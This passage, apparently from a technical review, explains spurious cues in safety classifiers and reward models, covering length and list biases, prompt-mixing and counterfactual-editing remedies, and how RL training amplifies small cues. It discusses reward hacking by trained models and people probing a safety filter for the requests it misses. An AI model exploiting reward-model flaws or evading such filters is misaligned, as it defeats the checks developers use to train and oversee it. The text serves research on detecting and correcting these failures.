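Text has no clear boundary between subject and background, as a photo of a deer does, and several of the cues above are partly legitimate. Prompt injections often come after a genuine task, because that is where a program inserts emails and web pages. A second request is therefore real evidence of an injection, even though a 90% refusal rate for harmless exam questions is far too high. Bricken and colleagues likewise remark that it makes sense for a model to associate academic formatting with innocent use. This is similar to using location as evidence about a species, except that anyone can change a prompt's formatting, whereas editing a picture does not change where the camera trap was.

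In safety classifiers, background-only tests measure false alarms, because removing the harmful content from a prompt makes "harmless" the correct label. The standard is different for a picture with its deer removed, which has no correct species, so accuracy is compared with chance. The prompt test is valid only if the edit changes the label. Automatic edits can leave some of the harm in place or produce odd sentences unlike anything in the training data, so people need to check at least a sample.

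The source of a text is also easier to lose than the site of a photograph, because people copy prompts from one collection to another. Fomin found that 10.5% of the data were exact copies shared between sources, all of them harmless prompts. Some "unseen" prompts had therefore been in the training data, and Fomin expects the gap to widen without them. Outsiders often can't tell which prompts are new to a commercial guard. Feng and colleagues note that the makers of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard don't disclose what their training data contain.

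The largest difference from ecological models is that some people choose their inputs to get past a safety filter. An ecologist who holds out 48 cameras can treat them as a sample of the places where the model will be used, so the average score is a reasonable forecast. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests in a test on held-out sources. If people who want harmful answers discover what the missed requests have in common, they will send more of that kind, and the share missed could rise far above 1% without any change in the classifier. Fomin warns that a small gap between random and grouped splits does not show how the filter will perform against such users, and recommends separate tests by people who try to defeat it.

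The ecological approach works better for false alarms, because ordinary users aren't trying to get their messages blocked. A new source of their messages is therefore like a new site. A company that wants to screen its customers' emails can hold out whole email collections and count how many harmless messages the filter flags. But one archive is only one site, so another company's rate could be much higher or lower than the one in six for Enron.

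## Spurious cues in reward models

Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training because people can't judge every answer. As the language model trains, it can find answers that the reward model scores wrongly, much as people trying to get past a safety filter look for inputs that it misclassifies.

### From pairs of answers to a score

To train a reward model, developers collect prompts with two answers each and ask people, or another AI model, which answer is better. The reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into preferences, the probability that answer *y*₁ beats *y*₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

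P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Training adjusts the model to lower the average of this loss, in which *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one:

loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋))

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1, the model gives the preferred answer a 73% probability of being chosen, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Anything that raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected answer's lowers the loss, whether it is a correct fact or a bulleted list.

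Developers then use the scores to train a second model, the one people will use. This model writes answers to many prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually maximises the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) minus a penalty, which is *β* times a measure of how far the model has moved from the starting model. A simpler method, best-of-*n*, leaves the second model unchanged. The model writes *n* answers to each prompt, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

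### Length and other cues

Length is the best-known spurious cue in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied it in three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to web questions, upvotes on technical answers, and automatically generated preferences between dialogue replies. Lengths are in tokens (words or parts of words).

| | Web questions | Technical answers | Dialogues |
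|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training on the scores | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the rise in score not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The top row works like a metadata-only baseline, and its accuracy on web questions is barely above chance. Length could therefore have added little to the reward model's accuracy on those questions, yet the scores followed length closely. This matters more for a reward model than for a species classifier, because the second model trains on the reward model's scores.

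Singhal and colleagues trace the dependence on length to a few easy pairs. Their reward models learned little from most pairs, and the models' confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer.

They also trained models with a reward that measured only length. These models beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, about as often as models trained with the learned reward (58%, 58% and 63%). The judges were AI models, which may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain these results. On web questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers than the length-trained model did (an average of 141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of the time.

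Scores still correlate with length in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 for a reward model from AllenAI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. A length correction, applied to data unlike the data used to fit it, raised the AllenAI model's correlation to 0.44 and made no clear difference to the Skywork model's.

A correlation can't show that the model is at fault, since the longer answers may have been better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer with more of one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and then rewrite the result without it. Because both versions in a pair were rewrites, traces of the rewriting couldn't easily favor either one. People judged 100 pairs for each feature.

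The reward models tested chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of all pairs, and on more than half of those that differed in jargon or vagueness. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that differed in lists, because people liked lists too.

Some of this seems to come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. If a model has no other way to distinguish the better answer, it will be right most often by always choosing the one with the list, so a moderate imbalance in the data can become a strong preference.

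The style of the model that wrote an answer can also act as a cue, as it can for safety classifiers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models memorise which model wrote an answer, along with other details of data collection. In a related result from the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models ranked answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models ranked the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference.

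A reward model can learn to favor flattery from AI-generated labels even when the labeling instructions discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma produced preferences by following Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and a reward model fitted to them gave flattery a positive weight. This model scores answers on named qualities, so the researchers could see the weight and change it. They could not have done this for a cue that was not among the named qualities.

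### Mixing answers across prompts

The closest parallel to mixing birdsong with sound from other territories is pairing prompts with answers written for other prompts. Singhal and colleagues tried a simple version by adding pairs that ranked an answer to the prompt above a random answer to another prompt. On web questions, the correlation between reward score and answer length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5%.

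Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, developed the idea further. They shuffled the dataset twice, so that each prompt A came together with two random prompts, B and C, and all six answers. The six answers form 15 pairs, which receive these labels when shown with prompt A:

| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A's two answers | 1 | The original preference |
| One of A's answers and one of B's or C's | 8 | A's answer wins |
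| Two answers from B and C | 6 | Tie |

When two answers tie, the model is trained to give each a 50% probability of being preferred. Liu and colleagues rank even the rejected answer to prompt A above an answer to another prompt, because they assume that the rejected answer is at least an acceptable reply to A.

Suppose every original pair has one long and one short answer, and the long one wins 80% of the time. Of the eight pairs in the middle row, four have answers of different lengths. A's long answer beats a short one in two of those, and A's short answer beats a long one in the other two. Adding the original pair makes five pairs with a winner and different lengths, and the long answer wins an average of 2.8 of them, or 56%. The ties add four more pairs in which length doesn't help.

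The added pairs weaken the link between length and preference across the whole training set, but not among answers to the right prompt. Suppose a model scores an answer to the wrong prompt 0 and an answer to the right prompt 10, or 11 if it is long. The model labels all the added pairs correctly and still chooses the longer answer in every original pair. Liu and colleagues argue that the added pairs eliminate the influence of features that don't depend on the prompt, but their argument doesn't cover this model, because its length bonus applies only when the answer fits the prompt. Answers that fit the prompt also matter most in use, since a chatbot's answers nearly always do.

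Whether mixing helps therefore has to be tested. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs. They ran an ordinary reward model on half of the mixed pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. The Chat Hard category in RewardBench contains pairs with subtle differences.

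| Category | Original pairs only | With mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

The effect on the chosen answers was clearer. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers, training on the mixed pairs cut the average length from 2,992 to 1,770 characters and raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 40.5% to 62.8%. So the new reward model relied less on length, even though its training data still allowed it to use length as a cue.

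The ties contributed little, although they train the model most directly to ignore surface features. In another test, which used the reward model's choices to train the second model, leaving out the ties lowered the adjusted win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7%. The training set had also more than tripled in size, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of mixing from that of extra training.

To test a known cue, Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers, then trained an ordinary reward model and one with mixed pairs on the altered data. They then added the same words at random to new answers and counted how often the highest-scoring answer contained them. If the words had no effect on the scores, this would happen about as often as the words occurred in the answers overall. The model trained with mixed pairs came closer to that rate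 than the ordinary one. The test is similar to a background swap because the researchers added the words at random. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) similarly added a flattering opening, and an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points on familiar data.

Later researchers mostly accept that mixing helps but find it crude or inefficient. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) calls it effective. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) object that mixing keeps many extra pairs even after filtering. They use ties between two good answers to the same prompt that differ only in surface features, which addresses the weakness in the example above. The method they work with trains the second model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, but uses the same kind of score difference.

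In their analysis, a tie changes the model in proportion to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the current difference between the two scores. This is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 when they differ by 1 and 0.96 when they differ by 4. A tie therefore has no effect if the model already gives both items the same score. Moya and colleagues achieved similar reductions with fewer ties by choosing the useful ones. They also note that collecting more preferences from the same source does not remove a spurious cue.

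### Hiding or replacing the prompt

An answer-only test hides the prompt and checks whether the scores change. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the problem statement barely affected the scores of solutions to reasoning problems, while changing numbers or disrupting the steps of a solution affected them much more. They conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem.

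A reward model's score for an answer without its prompt is harder to interpret than a camera-trap model's species prediction for an image without the animal, because the answer alone can contain real evidence of quality. A math solution often repeats the problem's numbers, for example, and an arithmetic mistake is visible without the question.

Replacing the prompt gives a clearer test of whether a reward model uses it. *Poolwise* (2026) describes a test that scores each answer with its own prompt and with several wrong ones. With four wrong prompts, a model that ignored the prompt would score the right one highest 20% of the time, by chance. A much higher rate shows that the model uses the prompt, but it could still favour long answers among those that fit.

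Recognising which prompt an answer belongs to is different from judging the answer's quality. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a decoder trained to recover the prompt from the answer. A measure based on this decoder was little better than chance at distinguishing preferred from rejected answers.

The best design changes the prompt so that the correct choice changes too. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four answers in different styles and has a language model write a realistic prompt to suit each one. In this crossed design, each answer is the best choice for one prompt and a worse choice for the other three, so a reward model that always ranked the same style first would be right for only one of the four prompts.

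### Changing the wording but not the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer in a pair is better. Some of the changes, such as paraphrases, keep the meaning, while others, such as typing errors, affect both answers.

Their most revealing test uses the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A model could therefore get a perfect score from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model must have used the content as well, or its accuracy would have fallen close to zero. Putting both solutions in the same format would show how accurate the model is without the format cue.

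Many of the other changes don't reverse a cue in this way. Typing errors, for example, may lower accuracy simply because they make the text harder to process, as blur makes a deer harder to recognize in a photo. These tests are useful for measuring how fragile a reward model is, but they are weaker evidence that it relies on a particular shortcut.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. In their loss, *s* is a quality rating and *y*′ is a paraphrase of *y*:

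loss = (*r*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + *α*(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′))²

With *α* = 10, the average drop in accuracy on Chat Hard after a change fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of this improvement came from accuracy on the original pairs falling from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but on the safety pairs it fell from 75.3% to 73.1%.

### Editing the qualities that matter

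Most of these methods depend on researchers knowing which cues to vary. *DynaCF* (2026) criticises many remedies for relying on fixed rules or lists of shortcuts chosen in advance. Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts instead from the qualities that make an answer good. A language model lists these qualities, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites existing answers to be better or worse in one of them. The researchers label the better version in each new pair as preferred. Like Liu and colleagues, they also show pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label those pairs ties.

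The same language model writes both the improved versions, which are labeled as preferred, and the damaged ones, which are labeled as rejected. If the two are about equally common, the model's style shouldn't predict the label.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models based on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly.

| Training data | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
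|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% | 81.22% |
| Answers mixed across prompts | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% | 82.54% |
| Crome | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% | 87.84% |

Crome had a higher average score than mixing in all six combinations of base model and reward model type, but a lower Chat Hard score in three of them. On the Crome paper's reconstruction of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, Crome did better on 21 of 23 changes.

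The effects of mixing on safety and reasoning were also the reverse of those in the original study. Liu and colleagues reported a gain on safety and a loss on reasoning, using the same base model but different training preferences. Mixing raised Chat Hard and the average in both studies, so those gains are more credible than the changes in safety and reasoning.

Some of Crome's advantage may come from the knowledge of the model that edits the answers, since that model supplies new examples of correct and incorrect content. The results in the table used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, Crome's lead over mixing on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on a strong editor. The remaining lead partly supports them, but the drop of about half suggests that the editor matters a good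 deal.

### Cues that are partly legitimate

An answer's length and format are often part of its quality, since a longer explanation may include a step that the reader needs and a list may be easier to follow. A camera trap's location is also useful information, because it helps indicate which species could be in a picture. But a location filter can use the same species list for every picture from a camera, whereas the best length for an answer depends on the prompt.

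Matching people's preferences is therefore a better target than making the scores independent of length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in the web-question data, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, probably partly because they discarded data. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models' preference for a feature with people's preference, using pairs that differ mainly in that feature. By this standard, the models' preference for lists was mostly acceptable, but their preference for jargon was not.

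However, the standard is only as reliable as its judges. A person can choose a flattering answer and later regret it. When the cue is flattery or confidence, developers also need to check answers against facts.

### How training enlarges a small cue

Training a language model against a reward model shifts its answers toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so a spurious cue that hardly matters on a fixed test set can come to dominate its answers. Wildlife classifiers lack this feedback because animals don't change their appearance in response to a classifier's scores.

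With the penalty described earlier, the best possible second model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(*r*/*β*). Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers contain a harmless phrase that adds 0.5 to the score and is otherwise unrelated to it. If *β* is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(5), or about 148, which raises the share of answers containing it from 1% to 60%.

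A fixed test set of answers from the starting model would hardly reveal the problem. Only about 2% of pairs would have the phrase in just one answer, so the phrase could change the reward model's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that the company used to train its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users selected it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

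Goblin mentions also rose in training samples without the Nerdy personality, by almost the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the pattern spread from the Nerdy training and that later training on the model's own answers may have reinforced it. A single mention in an answer is harmless, and there would have been no reason to count them in an ordinary accuracy test.

Removing one spurious cue from a reward can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused these shifts.

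Their explanation is that a model can shorten its answers by leaving out expressions of doubt, and that reward models favour confidence. This is plausible, though some of the lost accuracy could come from having fewer words in which to work out an answer. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a team that checked only that and answer length would have considered the correction a success.

Averages can hide a failed correction too. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, and the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores. For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original bias towards longer answers. The second model is trained to score higher within each prompt,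 so the correlation within prompts is the relevant one.

### Testing on the trained model's answers

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction to a reward model from one that shifts the problem to another cue, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because the correction's effect also depends on the model being trained. For example, one starting model may rarely sound confident, while another often does. The reward model gets the same test score in both cases, but training can push the two models in different directions.

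Developers should therefore retest a reward model on answers from the model trained with it. They can train that model briefly, or approximate training with best-of-*n*, which takes less compute, and then have people compare the new answers with the starting model's. If the reward model scores the new answers much higher but people see little improvement, the higher scores probably come from a spurious cue. Comparing answers of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did, shows how much of the increase comes from length.

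Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of remedies, and none reported enough to show that a correction had worked without shifting the problem elsewhere. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and using two starting models of different origin. A list of known cues would not have included goblins, so developers can also look for words and formats that have become much more common since training began, then compare the scores of answers to the same prompt with and without them.

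When the test exposes a problem, developers can use the new answers and the human judgements of them to help retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of such retraining on a simulated benchmark and found that the model trained against the reward model exploited it less with each round, though the gains diminished. Each round changes the answers again, so developers should test the reward model on the newest answers before adding any of them to the training data.
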